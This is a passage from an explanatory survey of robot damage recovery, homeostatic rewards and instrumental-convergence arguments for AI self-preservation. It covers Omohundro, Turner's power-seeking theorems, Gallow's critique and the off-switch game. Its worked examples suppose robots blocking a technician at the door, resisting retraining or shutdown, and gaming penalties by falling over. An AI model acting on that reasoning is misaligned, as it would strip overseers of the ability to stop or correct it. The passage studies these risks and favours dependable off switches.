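*Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots* (2025) presents a method for conventional six-legged robots that first finds a stable posture and then searches for a gait, which makes the search easier. The paper reports a test on a physical robot and covers the loss of one or two legs, but leaves partial damage to a leg for later work. *Robust Embodied Self-Identification of Morphology in Damaged Multi-Legged Robots* (2025) presents a way to infer from motion-sensor data which limbs a robot has lost.

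### Learning a self-model by looking

Cameras allow a robot to build a more detailed model of its body than tilt sensors do, but the robot must first distinguish its body from everything else in view. *Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (2026), a survey, describes a humanoid that does this by sending commands to its motors and identifying the body that moves in step with them as its own. It can do so among several other bodies, without labels or a prior model of its joints. It then builds a three-dimensional model of itself, which it uses to reach for things, plan around obstacles and copy human movements. It can also check the model against new observations and correct it if its body changes.

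Other researchers have worked on how a self-model represents the robot's body. *Learning High-Fidelity Robot Self-Model with Articulated 3D Gaussian Splatting* (2025) represents the body as many small, soft-edged blobs that move with the joints. *Analytic Robot Self-Model* (2026) learns the axes along which the joints move, so the same model can both draw the robot and help control it.

### Repair with parts from other robots

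A robot that adapts to damage by improving its gait or self-model still has a broken part. *Robot Metabolism* (Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues, 2024), from Lipson's group at Columbia University, explores robots that replace parts and grow by adding them. The robots are built from motorized bars that extend from 28 to 43 cm and have a magnet at each end. A single bar can only crawl forwards and backwards. Six bars formed a triangle and a three-pointed star, which then joined and folded into a tetrahedron.

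The tetrahedron then picked up a seventh bar and used it as a walking stick, which made it 66.5 per cent faster down a 10-degree slope. Each step covered less ground but took 16 seconds instead of 36.

The group also tested two kinds of repair. In one, structures crawled off a 30 cm ledge, broke apart and reassembled, although several attempts failed when bars rolled away. In the other, a tetrahedron dropped a "dead" walking stick and picked up a replacement. The designers had programmed every bar to contract and let go when its battery ran low, so that it would not burden the rest of the robot. Losing that bar may help the larger structure last longer.

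A person controlled all the physical experiments from a keyboard, so they show that the hardware can be repaired this way, but not whether a robot could do it alone. Folding the flat structure into a tetrahedron took the operator 37 attempts, during which the researchers also adjusted the arena. They then ran 2,000 simulations in which the bars moved at random for 20 minutes. The flat structure formed in 44.3 per cent of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. Wyder and colleagues argue that the tetrahedron would have formed with more runs and more time, and that the bars could therefore grow even by acting at random. A practised operator's success is weak evidence for that.

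They expect that people will eventually be unable to maintain the growing number of robots, so the robots will have to maintain their own bodies. The modular robots of Yu and colleagues can't do this either, since a person has to bolt on any new part.

### What recovery preserves

These robots keep working after damage that would stop an ordinary machine, but their programs mostly measure movement. Cully's robot scores a gait by the distance it covers in five seconds. Suppose the robot has a cracked leg, and one gait covers 1.5 m but worsens the crack, while another covers 1.3 m and spares the leg. The search selects the faster gait and looks for a new one if the leg later breaks. A robot that aimed to last would choose the slower gait. An engineer could encourage that choice by also rewarding the robot for staying within its body's limits, but Cully's search can recover from damage without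 such a reward.

Reinforcement learning comes closer to self-preservation. In Kumar's simulations, a trial lasted up to 1,000 steps but ended early if the robot sank too low or tilted too far. Walking at the target speed earned seven points per step before penalties, so a robot that fell after 200 steps could lose up to 5,600 points, if later points counted in full. Staying upright therefore gave the robot more time to score, as recharging did for Floreano and Mondada's robots. This resembles instrumental self-preservation, although the trained network may only repeat what worked, without predicting the consequences of a fall.

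The effect also depends on the balance of points. If every step lost more points in penalties than it earned, a robot could improve its total by falling over at once. Kumar and colleagues had a milder problem. Their robot learned to stand still when training started with full penalties for effort and jerky movement, so they introduced the penalties gradually. Yu and colleagues also had to adjust their training to keep robots from learning to stand still. Standing still makes a fall unlikely, but these robots did it because moving lost them points.

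A self-model does not give a robot a wish to keep running either. *Evidence of an Emergent "Self" in Continual Robot Learning* (2026) cites the philosophers John Locke and Derek Parfit, both known for their work on personal identity, alongside the 2006 robot. But that robot's model described the size and arrangement of its limbs, which the robot used to plan a gait, and included nothing about whether the robot would keep running. A more capable machine might use a self-model to predict that it was about to stop, but the prediction would change its behaviour only if the machine had a goal that stopping would affect.

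The ability to recover could still make a robot harder to stop. A controller that responds to a loss of speed does not detect who or what caused it. If a technician locked a robot's knee to hold it in place, a controller like LocoFormer might have it walking on three legs a few seconds later, as it would after an accident. Cutting the power would still stop it. In a body like Yu's, each module has its own battery, so switching off one may leave the others moving, although shutting down the remote computer would cut off their commands. As robots get better at working around damage, their designers have more need to provide an off switch that does not rely on disabling a part.

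## Robots rewarded for keeping their own bodies in balance

The robots that recovered from a broken leg learned from scores that mostly measured movement. Homeostatic rewards instead depend on the condition of the body, such as its charge and temperature, so a robot that learns protective behaviour from them is rewarded directly for preserving itself.

### A reward for getting closer to the target

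Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, wanted to explain how animals learn to deal with hunger, thirst and cold. Older theories of homeostasis described the response to a shortage, such as eating, but not how an animal learns where to find food. Reinforcement learning explained how behaviour improves with reward, but left the modeller to decide what counts as a reward. Keramati and Gutkin joined the two with a quantity called drive, which measures how far the body is from its targets:

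drive = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Each h is the current value of one variable and each h* is its target. The numbers n and m set the shape of the function, and when both are 2, drive is ordinary straight-line distance. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces drive:

reward = drive before − drive after

Suppose the storeroom robot has a target charge of 80 per cent and a target motor temperature of 40 °C, and one percentage point counts as much as one degree. Docking adds 30 points of charge and warms the motors by 10 degrees. Resting uses 5 points of charge and cools them by 20 degrees. With n and m at 2, the rewards are:

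| Robot's state | Drive now | Reward for docking | Reward for resting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge 40%, motors 40 °C | 40.0 | +25.9 | −9.2 |
| Charge 70%, motors 60 °C | 22.4 | −13.7 | +7.4 |

Docking is the better choice for the first robot but not for the second, which is already hot and would overshoot its target charge. With a reward of one point per docking, both robots would get the same reward for docking.

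Keramati and Gutkin set n > m > 1, so a given improvement is worth more when the body is further from its target. With n at 4 and m at 2, for example, the drive from a single variable is the square of its deviation. Reducing the deviation from 10 to 9 then gives a reward of 19, while reducing it from 2 to 1 gives 3. The same settings make a severe need reduce the value of satisfying a different one. They also make the agent cautious, in that it prefers frequent small deviations to rare large ones.

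The formula rewards single steps, so it is not obvious that collecting the most reward keeps the body stable over a lifetime. Keramati and Gutkin proved that it does, provided that the learner discounts the future, meaning that it multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, with γ below 1. For a robot that runs indefinitely, the sum works out as

total discounted reward = drive at the start − (1 − γ) × discounted sum of all later drives

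The starting drive is fixed, so the only way to raise the total is to keep later drives low. Without discounting, only the first and last drives would affect the total, so a robot could overheat badly in between without lowering it, as long as it had cooled down by the end.

Because later drives count, an agent can also benefit from acting before anything has gone wrong. In an animal experiment that Keramati and Gutkin simulated, a cue came before each injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days, the animals learned to counteract the cooling when the cue appeared, so the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. When the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. The simulated agent learned the same early response from the homeostatic reward alone.

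A learner might still kill itself while finding out which states are dangerous. In another simulation, an agent started 30 units from its target and moved one unit at a time. In a million steps it never went more than 40 units from the target, because each step away brought a small punishment before it had gone far. This protection works only when danger increases gradually. A robot near the top of a staircase may get no such warning, since its charge and temperature can be perfect until it falls.

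Two other limits matter for robots. *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021), which extends the original theory, notes that the theory keeps the internal state constant while the agent does nothing. A real battery drains even when the robot is idle. The reward also depends on an estimate of what an action does to the body, and the estimate can be wrong. A reviewer for eLife, which published the theory, objected that obesity and drug-taking are plainly not homeostatic. Keramati and Gutkin suggest that animals judge food by its taste before digesting it, so saccharin, which has no calories, can seem more useful than it is. Similarly, a robot with a faulty thermometer would keep its reading in range while its motors burned out.

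### Learning to eat, drink and sleep

Naoto Yoshida, a researcher in Japan, has spent much of the past decade testing what agents learn when they get only such rewards. In simulations by Yoshida (2018), agents learned to eat food, avoid poison and stabilize their essential variables, including in worlds they had to perceive by sight. Their only reward came from their internal state, with no separate points for reaching food.

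Yoshida et al. (2021), in *Embodiment Perspective of Reward Definition for Behavioural Homeostasis*, moved on to agents that have to control their bodies movement by movement. They compared several ways of turning internal state into reward and found that rewarding reductions in drive worked best. This is a little surprising, because the equation for total reward implies that punishing an agent at every step by the size of its drive should favour the same behaviour in the long run. Agents therefore probably just learn more easily when rewarded for reducing drive.

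*Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of this work, describes coordinated whole-body movement as a side effect of needing food. A hungry agent far from food can reduce its drive only by getting there, so it learns to move. As in Floreano and Mondada's arena, though, the designers built a world in which moving leads to food. *Unexpected Capability of Homeostasis for Open-ended Learning* applies the method to Crafter, a simulated survival world with a wider range of things to do.

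The most detailed picture of what such an agent does with its time comes from a reward of a different shape. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, put agents in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells of which an agent sees only the 9 by 11 around it. Cows provide food and become scarce where the agent has eaten them. Lakes provide water, and predators chase an agent that comes into view. Hunger and thirst eventually reduce health, and the agent dies when its health reaches zero. At each step it earns

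0.1 × (1 + s(health) + s(food) + s(drink) + s(energy))

where s is +1 if the variable is above half its maximum and −1 if it is below. An agent with all four above half earns 0.5 points per step. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe the reward as positive only when all four are above the threshold, but by their equation an agent with two above and two below still earns 0.1.

The agents earned no extra reward for going far above the threshold, and after training they did not overeat. They ate about once every 95 steps, drank in 3.4 per cent of steps and slept in 26 per cent. They could sleep only when energy had fallen below half, so they had to give up some reward before they could recover. They typically slept in corners, where predators reached them less often. In a new arena, an agent first explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to places where it had found food. Agents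 whose networks had no memory did much worse. The agents were not directly rewarded for exploring or sleeping in corners, so they had learned both behaviours because these helped maintain the four variables.

AlphaGalileo's *A Life-Inspired Framework for More Autonomous and Adaptive AI* describes a set of tests that could make such agents easier to compare. An agent must keep its satiation, hydration, temperature and damage within viable ranges. In one task, it must also weigh the benefit of a resource against the risk of injury.

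### Heat, hunger and physical robots

Keeping motors cool is one of the few bodily needs that legged robots already have. Their motors heat up under load, and overheating can trigger a protective shutdown that ends the walk. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the controller the motor temperatures and added rewards for keeping them within limits. A real Unitree A1, a four-legged robot, then ran for over 27 minutes, compared with about 7 without the heat rewards. Because the robot was also rewarded for walking, the result shows that such rewards can protect hardware during a task, but not that a physical robot can develop all its behaviour from bodily needs.

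Yoshida and colleagues cite a 2024 preprint by Yoshida, Kanazawa and Kuniyoshi as evidence that homeostatic rewards can work on a real robot. The social robot Mini comes from another tradition, in which robots have needs modelled on those of animals. In *A Bio-Inspired Dopamine Model for Robots with Autonomous Decision-Making*, Mini trained in simulation and then ran for 300 steps while its software tracked hunger, thirst, boredom and fatigue. Mini is a real robot, but it does not drink, and its thirst is a number in a program. Its overall well-being score rose from 50 to about 90 out of 100. The score could not reach 100 because Mini could deal with only one need at a time while the others grew.

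The University of Tsukuba's *Survival Robot* describes outdoor robots whose learning is based on their real need for energy. They measure the current flowing into and out of the battery during each action, and use the energy balance to learn which strategies keep them running. The description gives aims but no results.

Robots can also regulate several needs without learning from a reward. The agent in *Biomimetic self-regulation in intrinsically motivated robots* uses a built-in neural model, based on desert lizards, to balance temperature with energy, hydration, security and mating. It did better than a version that could not sense its internal state, which supports giving a machine information about its own body whether its behaviour is learned or built in.

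### Giving a machine something to lose

Mini's thirst matters only because the program counts it. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019), Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio proposed building machines for which such needs would matter physically. Engineers usually make robots tough, but Man and Damasio suggested starting with soft, easily damaged bodies full of sensors, so that a machine would have to look after itself and have a stake in what happened to it. They hoped this would produce something equivalent to feeling, and behaviour that made better sense in new situations.

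Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, define a body as vulnerable if its internal state affects its ability to regulate that state, so that regulation gets harder as the body's condition worsens. A robot that moves more slowly as its battery runs down is vulnerable because it takes longer to reach the charger, but a robot whose hunger score rises without affecting its motors is not. Horibe and Yoshida (2024), in *Emergence of Implicit World Models from Mortal Agents*, also take up this idea and discuss homeostasis as an objective that could keep an agent learning without a fixed endpoint.

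A machine can be vulnerable without having a soft body. *Need is All You Need* describes a neural network that classifies handwritten digits, and the digits it sees can raise or lower its learning rate. Recognizing them correctly helps the network regulate its own ability to learn. The design is meant to help it adapt when the relation between images and correct answers changes. This is useful but more modest than what Man and Damasio hoped for, since a change in learning rate is not evidence of feeling.

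In 2023 Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, extended the proposal to how machines treat people. In *Preventing antisocial robots* they argued that a machine resembles a sociopath if it recognizes emotions and acts out a suitable response but isn't affected by those emotions. They thought a vulnerable machine could have fuller empathy, and that such empathy was necessary to keep capable AI from doing harm.

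The argument depends on caring about one's own condition leading to caring about someone else's. A person who has been hungry may understand hunger better, but could use that understanding to help or exploit others. Yoshida and Man tested whether the first kind of caring leads to the second.

### Two agents and one supply of food

Their simplest experiment has two simulated agents and is modelled on capuchin monkeys that share food through a mesh. One agent, the Possessor, has food. At each step it can eat, which sets its own energy to high, or pass the food, which sets the Partner's energy to high. The Partner can do nothing. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of falling to low at each step, and the run ends if either agent stays low for ten steps in a row.

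The Possessor's own drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man trained it under four conditions. In the first, only its own drive counted. In the second, it could also see the Partner's energy, which they call cognitive empathy. In the third, which they call affective empathy, it could not see the Partner's energy, but its reward came from reducing a combined drive:

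own drive + 0.5 × Partner's drive

The fourth condition combined coupled drives with the ability to see the Partner's energy. Across 20 training runs per condition, the agents survived for long periods only when their drives were coupled. An agent that could only see the Partner's hunger did no better than one that could not. With coupling alone, the Possessor passed food often and indiscriminately. When it could also see the Partner's energy, it passed food more selectively, when the Partner's energy was low.

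The result also held when the agents had to move. On a strip of five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. In a two-dimensional field, both agents could move and find food, and either could have an accident that left it too weak to move until the other fed it. Agents without coupling did not learn to help there either, even though each might later need the other to rescue it.

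Yoshida and Man then removed the Possessor's direct access to the Partner's energy. Each agent instead produced an outward "expression", a set of five numbers calculated from its internal state. The Possessor learned to infer its own state from its own expressions, then applied what it had learned to the Partner. On the five-position strip, pairs lasted about 2,600 steps on average when the Possessor could see the Partner's expressions and their drives were coupled, compared with about 360 when it could see the expressions but the drives were not coupled. This is the part of the experiment in which having needs of one's own contributes to empathy, since the Possessor used its own body as a guide to the Partner's. It worked because the experimenters gave both agents the same rule for turning states into expressions, a rule that people and robots do not share.

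In every case, the Possessor helped because the experimenters had written the Partner's needs into its drive. If they had removed the Possessor's own needs and kept the Partner's, the formula would have made it pass food all the time. The experiment therefore supports coupling as a way to produce helping, but gives little support to the claim that a machine must be vulnerable before it will help anyone.

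### Whether such a machine would resist people

A machine rewarded for maintaining its own condition may act against people who threaten that condition. The agents in ForageWorld learned to avoid predators because predators reduced their health. A homeostatic reward does not distinguish people from other threats, so a robot could learn to treat a technician who regularly removes its battery like a predator.

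How far this applies to an off switch depends on the form of the reward. Under Keramati and Gutkin's formula, the total reward still to come can never exceed the current drive, however long the robot runs. The hot robot in the table, with a drive of 22.4, can gain at most 22.4 more points. A robot exactly at its targets can gain nothing by continuing and may lose points when its battery drains. If switching off ends the rewards, that robot has no incentive to prevent it, while one with a low battery has a limited incentive to recharge first. ForageWorld, by contrast, gives an agent 0.5 points for every step it lives with all four variables above half, so an agent that is switched off loses 0.5 points for each further step it would have lived in that condition.

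Yoshida and Man's experiment happens to support this. When the Partner starved, the run ended for the Possessor too, so an agent that gained from lasting longer would have had a reason to feed the Partner. The uncoupled Possessor let it starve. It could keep its own energy high just by eating, and once its energy was high it had no more reward to earn, so it lost no reward when the run ended. The property that makes a homeostatic machine easier to switch off also left the Possessor with no reason to feed a partner it needed in order to continue.

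The formula is less reassuring when people leave the robot running but make its condition worse. If a technician unplugs the charger every morning, the robot's drive rises over the following hours. The robot could learn to respond to the technician's footsteps, much as the animals learned to warm themselves before the ethanol arrived. It might charge early, which would do no harm, or block the doorway. The reward favours whichever response keeps drive lower, unless the designers have made blocking impossible or penalised it. None of the experiments with homeostatic rewards described above included a person trying to interrupt the agent, so they do not show which response a robot would learn.

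Coupling is the reply that follows most naturally from Christov-Moore and colleagues' proposal, because a robot that shares people's distress is worse off when it causes it. But the result depends on how much weight the robot gives to the other person's drive. Suppose unplugging the charger raises the robot's drive by 10 and lowers the technician's by 15. At the weight of 0.5 that Yoshida and Man used, the combined drive rises by 2.5, so the robot does better by keeping the charger plugged in. At a weight of 1, it falls by 5, so the robot does better by letting the charger be unplugged. Fisher's proposal, in which a machine compares damage to itself with harm to people, raises much the same problem of choosing weights.

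Even a large weight covers only the needs that the robot can detect. An engineer who wants to switch off a robot because its software has a fault may be well fed, warm and calm, so the coupled drive gives the robot no reason to yield. And if the robot infers distress from expressions, as the Possessor did, it can earn as much reward by making someone look content as by helping them. An override that works regardless of the robot's drive would deal with both cases, without requiring the robot to feel anything.

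## When self-preservation follows from some other goal

A robot with a homeostatic reward gets points for looking after its body, but one that gets points only for delivering boxes may also come to protect itself, because it can't deliver any once it stops running. Steve Omohundro, an AI researcher, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argue that almost any goal gives a sufficiently capable machine the same reason to stay on.

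### The argument in five premises

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a 2008 lecture, gives the example of a robot that plays chess. He reasons that the robot will play no more games if someone turns it off, which is a very bad outcome by its own values, so it will act strongly to prevent that. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do if it is dead. He is replying to people such as Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who see no reason for AI to have a self-preservation instinct unless someone builds one in. Russell thinks the machine needs no such instinct, because it has an objective and knows that it will fail if someone switches it off.

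Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. The machine has a goal that it can still advance.
2. The goal will fare worse if the machine is off than if it keeps running.
3. The machine can make a switch-off less likely, at a cost smaller than the gain.
4. It can predict all this, or its training has reinforced behaviour that has the same effect.
5. It chooses actions by how far they advance the goal, and nothing in the goal counts against interfering with the switch.

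If all five hold, the machine will interfere, which is instrumental self-preservation. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "instrumental convergence" for the wider claim that machines with very different goals will tend to pursue the same few means, such as staying on and acquiring resources.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, accepts that the reasoning fails for "perverse" goals, such as turning oneself off, but considers these irrelevant to most real systems. It also fails for some ordinary goals. A robot with one last box to deliver loses nothing if someone switches it off after the delivery. Omohundro also extends the argument to companies, insect hives and bacteria. But a bacterium can't work out that dying would stop it from achieving a goal, and natural selection already explains why it protects itself, so it is poor evidence for what a reasoning machine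 would do.

### What a switch-off costs

Suppose the storeroom robot earns r points per step for as long as it runs, and values each reward at 0.95 of what it would be worth one step sooner. Running on is then worth

r + 0.95r + 0.95²r + … = r / (1 − 0.95) = 20r

Suppose a robot earns a reward of r for each step it works and discounts rewards by a factor of 0.95 per step, so working forever is worth 20r. A technician is on her way to switch it off. The robot can stop her by blocking the door for three steps, during which it earns nothing, and then go back to work for good. Blocking the door is worth 0.95³ × 20r, or about 17.1r, while being switched off is worth 0.

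| Points per step | Payment at switch-off | Accept the switch-off | Prevent it at no cost | Prevent it with three idle steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 17.1 |
| −1 | 0 | 0 | −20 | −17.1 |
| +1 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 17.1 |
| +2 | 20 | 20 | 40 | 34.3 |

In the first row, the robot does better by blocking the door. This would be true even if blocking took 45 steps, because about 2 points would be left to earn and the robot earns nothing while off. In the second row, the robot loses a point at every step, so it does better switched off and would press the switch itself if it could reach it.

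The third row shows a possible remedy. If the robot receives 20 points when someone switches it off, it is indifferent between being switched off and running on, and even a small loss of points from interfering makes accepting the better choice. But the reward has to match what the robot would have earned. If a busy week doubles what the robot would earn, as in the fourth row, it blocks the door again. If its earnings halve, running on is worth only 10 points, and the robot gains by getting someone to switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reports that Soares and others had already looked for a way to make an agent accept being switched off without otherwise changing its behaviour, and found that indifference was the best they could achieve.

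An engineer could also change what the robot gets points for. If the robot gets points for every box that reaches the door, no matter who carries it, and a second robot is ready to take over at the same speed, switching the first robot off doesn't lower its score.

### Bonuses for staying upright

The same arithmetic applies to simulated walking robots. If a robot loses more points in penalties than it earns by walking, it scores best by falling over at once, which ends the trial. Designers often prevent this by adding a fixed bonus for every time step that the robot stays upright.

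A bonus for each step a robot stays upright affects which behavior is best only if the trial can end, because a robot that falls then stops collecting it. In a task that never ended, with a discount of 0.95, an extra 2 points per step would add 40 points to the value of every possible way of behaving, so the best one would not change. When falling ends the trial, a robot that loses 1 point per step does better to fall. Adding 2 points per step makes it gain 1 point per step instead, so it does better to stay upright. In setting a bonus to get the robot to walk, the engineer also sets how much it loses when the trial ends.

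Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) proved a general version of this in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment it might be in and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it stops observing and acting for good.

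They showed that an agent with such a shortfall behaves exactly as if death were a state with zero reward forever, without anyone having to program that reward in. A version of the agent that knows its environment avoids any action that leads to certain, immediate death, provided that rewards are never negative and some other action has a value above zero. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available. Shifting the reward range from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0 therefore turns death from the worst outcome into the best.

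Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a safety device. A machine that received them would destroy itself once it became capable enough to do so, before it could improve itself further. They admit that a suicidal machine is a risk in itself and that giving it a safe way to die would be hard. It would also be difficult to get any work out of the machine, because a storeroom robot that loses a point per step loses the fewest points by switching itself off as soon as it can.

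### Learning from a danger that ends the learner

An agent that does not know its environment can also come to underestimate its risk of death, because it never observes its own death. Suppose a robot starts out thinking it equally likely that a ramp is safe or that it destroys one in ten of the robots that cross it. Each time the robot crosses and survives, it considers the ramp less likely to be dangerous. It puts that probability at 26 per cent after 10 crossings and 4 per cent after 30, even if the ramp is dangerous. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of its risk of death on the path it follows goes to zero in this way, whatever the true risk. But if AIXI has always avoided a cliff, it can go on believing that jumping off would kill it.

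A physical robot that learned only from its own experience could not learn from a fatal accident. Training in simulation avoids this problem because the training program keeps running after a simulated robot dies. When the robot falls, the program records the lost reward and adjusts the controller for the next attempt, so thousands of simulated deaths can teach the controller to avoid dying.

### Counting the goals that favour staying on

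Martin and colleagues' agent always gets zero reward for being dead. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) instead let the off state have any reward, like every other state, and asked how often it would be the best state to end up in.

Their theorems apply to a world with a finite number of states and actions, in which the agent always knows what state it is in and rewards depend only on the state. The agent follows an optimal policy, meaning that no other way of behaving would earn more. Any reward function can be rearranged by assigning the same rewards to the states in a different order. A statement holds for "most reward functions" if, for every reward function, at least as many of its possible rearrangements favour the statement as oppose it.

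Suppose the storeroom robot can stay for good at the shelf, at the door or in the off state, and the rewards for these are 0, 1 and 2 in some order. The off state gets the 2 in two of the six possible orders, and in the other four the robot earns more by staying on. If there are nine places to stay besides the off state, staying on is best in nine tenths of the orders. The proof uses the fact that whenever the off state is best, swapping its reward with that of another place gives a reward function for which the off state is no longer best.

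Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximize their average reward tend to avoid shutdown in many such worlds. Their example is the video game Pac-Man, with its usual rules of movement but without its usual score. If a ghost catches the player, the game ends permanently. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other outcomes, so avoiding the ghost is optimal for most reward functions, even though few of them resemble the real score.

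Turner and colleagues also define power formally, as roughly the reward per step that an optimal agent could get from a state onwards, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in the off state has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in the one it chooses has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. In these theorems, optimal actions usually lead to more power, but not always. In one small world they describe, the action that leads to more power is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

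The shutdown result applies only to average reward over an endless future, where rewards collected before the robot settles into its long-run behavior don't count. At a discount rate of 0.95, a robot may do better to collect a large reward nearby and then shut down. Turner and colleagues have another theorem that covers every discount rate, but it requires symmetries that they say are hard to satisfy.

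The count also depends on how the modeller defines the robot's possible states. If "off at the shelf" and "off at the door" are separate states with separate rewards, the storeroom robot has four possible end states, two of which are off. Some form of being off is then best in half the rearrangements, but being switched off on the spot is best in only a quarter.

### From optimal agents to trained ones

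Trained controllers are rarely optimal. A 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, does not require optimality and covers any procedure that people can redirect towards different outcomes by changing a setting, such as the reward function. This includes every procedure whose choices depend only on the expected utility of outcomes. If a machine can reach far more outcomes by staying on than by shutting down, it will stay on under most settings.

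*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner's thesis, applies this to learned behaviour. It predicts that trained policies will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward, "insofar as" they optimize the reward they were trained on. The theorem does not establish to what extent they do, which is an empirical question. A trained robot may keep up a habit, such as docking, after the habit no longer brings reward. The prediction includes no measurements of trained agents, so it is best read as a reason to test them.

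### Objections to the count

Designers try to pick a reward function that produces useful behaviour, rather than picking one at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that it may still be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. If 99 per cent of possible reward functions favour avoiding shutdown, an engineer learns little from that about the one she has written, which she can check directly, as in the storeroom example. The percentage is more useful when she does not know what goal her training has produced.

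In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow questions whether random goals favour staying switched on. He draws an agent's desires at random and uses standard decision theory to see which choices they favour. He finds that when there are only two options, each is equally likely to be the better one. When there are more, random desires favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's desires, or provide more choices later. He finds no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concludes that the argument gives at best weak support to the idea that superintelligent machines would probably cause a catastrophe.

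The first and third biases can conflict when a robot chooses whether to stay on, because being off is predictable but staying on keeps choices open. Suppose switching off leads to one certain outcome, and the robot has two ways to carry on, each leading by chance to one of its own four possible outcomes. If the robot's values for the outcomes are drawn independently from a normal distribution, switching off is best about 40 per cent of the time and each alternative about 30 per cent. If the robot can instead choose freely among the eight outcomes of carrying on, switching off is best only one time in nine.

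The disagreement between Gallow and Turner depends a good deal on how much control a running machine has over what happens next. A capable machine that can steer towards the outcome it values most has much more to lose than one that only faces an uncertain future. When a critic asked which bias would be strongest in a particular decision, Gallow replied that he had no idea.

Another objection is that Gallow treats the value of each outcome as independent of the others, whereas a robot that values a box at the door will probably value most outcomes in which one is there. Gallow has replied that he chose the most natural way to spread probability over desires, and that anyone who rejects it should say which distribution makes power-seeking likely. That demand is fair, and it applies equally to Turner's method of counting.

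*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines two existing accounts of what it means for an act to "promote" a goal, one of them based on probability, and argues that neither supports the dangerous conclusion. The definition matters in practice because, if nobody was going to press the switch, disabling it does not make the delivery of boxes any more likely.

Survival is also separate from keeping the same goal. If engineers retrain a delivery robot to sweep floors, it keeps running but stops delivering boxes. Omohundro thinks the robot should resist that too. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If that is right, a machine could have a reason to resist being switched off but no reason to resist retraining.

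### Machines with no switch in their world

The philosopher Maarten Boudry finds the whole argument weak and speculative. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that chess programs have far surpassed the best human players without becoming harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation has to come from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

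Omohundro said in his lecture that a chess robot would resist being unplugged unless its designers were very careful. Chess programs are a good counterexample to his more sweeping statements like this one, but they don't show that the argument is invalid. A chess program compares positions on a board, and none of its moves affects the power supply. It can neither represent being switched off nor prevent it, so the third and fourth premises both fail. A stronger program of the same kind searches the same board more effectively.

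The same applies to a robot that is never switched off during training, because no behaviour can increase its reward by preventing a switch-off. Nor can a robot learn to prevent a switch-off that comes at a fixed time whatever it does. It can learn to interfere only if switch-offs happen during training, reduce its reward and depend on something it does. For instance, it might drive behind a shelf by accident and earn more reward on days when the technician cannot find it to switch it off.

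An engineer can therefore keep a simple controller from learning to resist shutdown by keeping the switch out of its reach during training. This precaution is less reliable for a machine that can reason about unfamiliar situations, because it could learn about electricity in one setting and infer in another that a certain plug keeps it running. Omohundro's argument requires only that a system have some ability to predict the effects of its actions.

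Preston Estep, of the Mind First Foundation, objects that the best current AI systems lack the fixed final goal that the argument assumes. *Instrumental succession* (Estep, 2026) compares a language model's goals to the water in a river, which is always there but never the same, because users bring their own goals and take them away again. Estep accepts the general idea of instrumental means, and he thinks people already pursue those means on behalf of AI systems, for example by protecting them from attack and termination and supplying them with energy and computing power.

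The argument also applies to temporary goals. Suppose someone tells a machine to move 50 boxes, and it has moved 20 when a second person reaches for the switch. Until the job is done, being switched off would defeat the machine's goal. Because that goal is temporary, though, the machine has less to lose than Omohundro's chess robot and no reason to protect itself between jobs.

### A robot that is unsure what people want

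Hadfield-Menell and colleagues set out to change the last premise, that nothing in the goal counts against interfering. Their robot tries to do what is best for a person but does not know exactly what that is. It can act at once and bypass its off switch, turn itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to either allow the plan or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot plans to restack some boxes and estimates that this is equally likely to be worth +10 or −6 to the person. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and turning itself off is worth 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and she knows what she wants, she lets it go ahead in the good case and switches it off in the bad one. Waiting is then worth 5 on average, because her decision reflects information the robot lacks, so the robot does better to leave the switch working.

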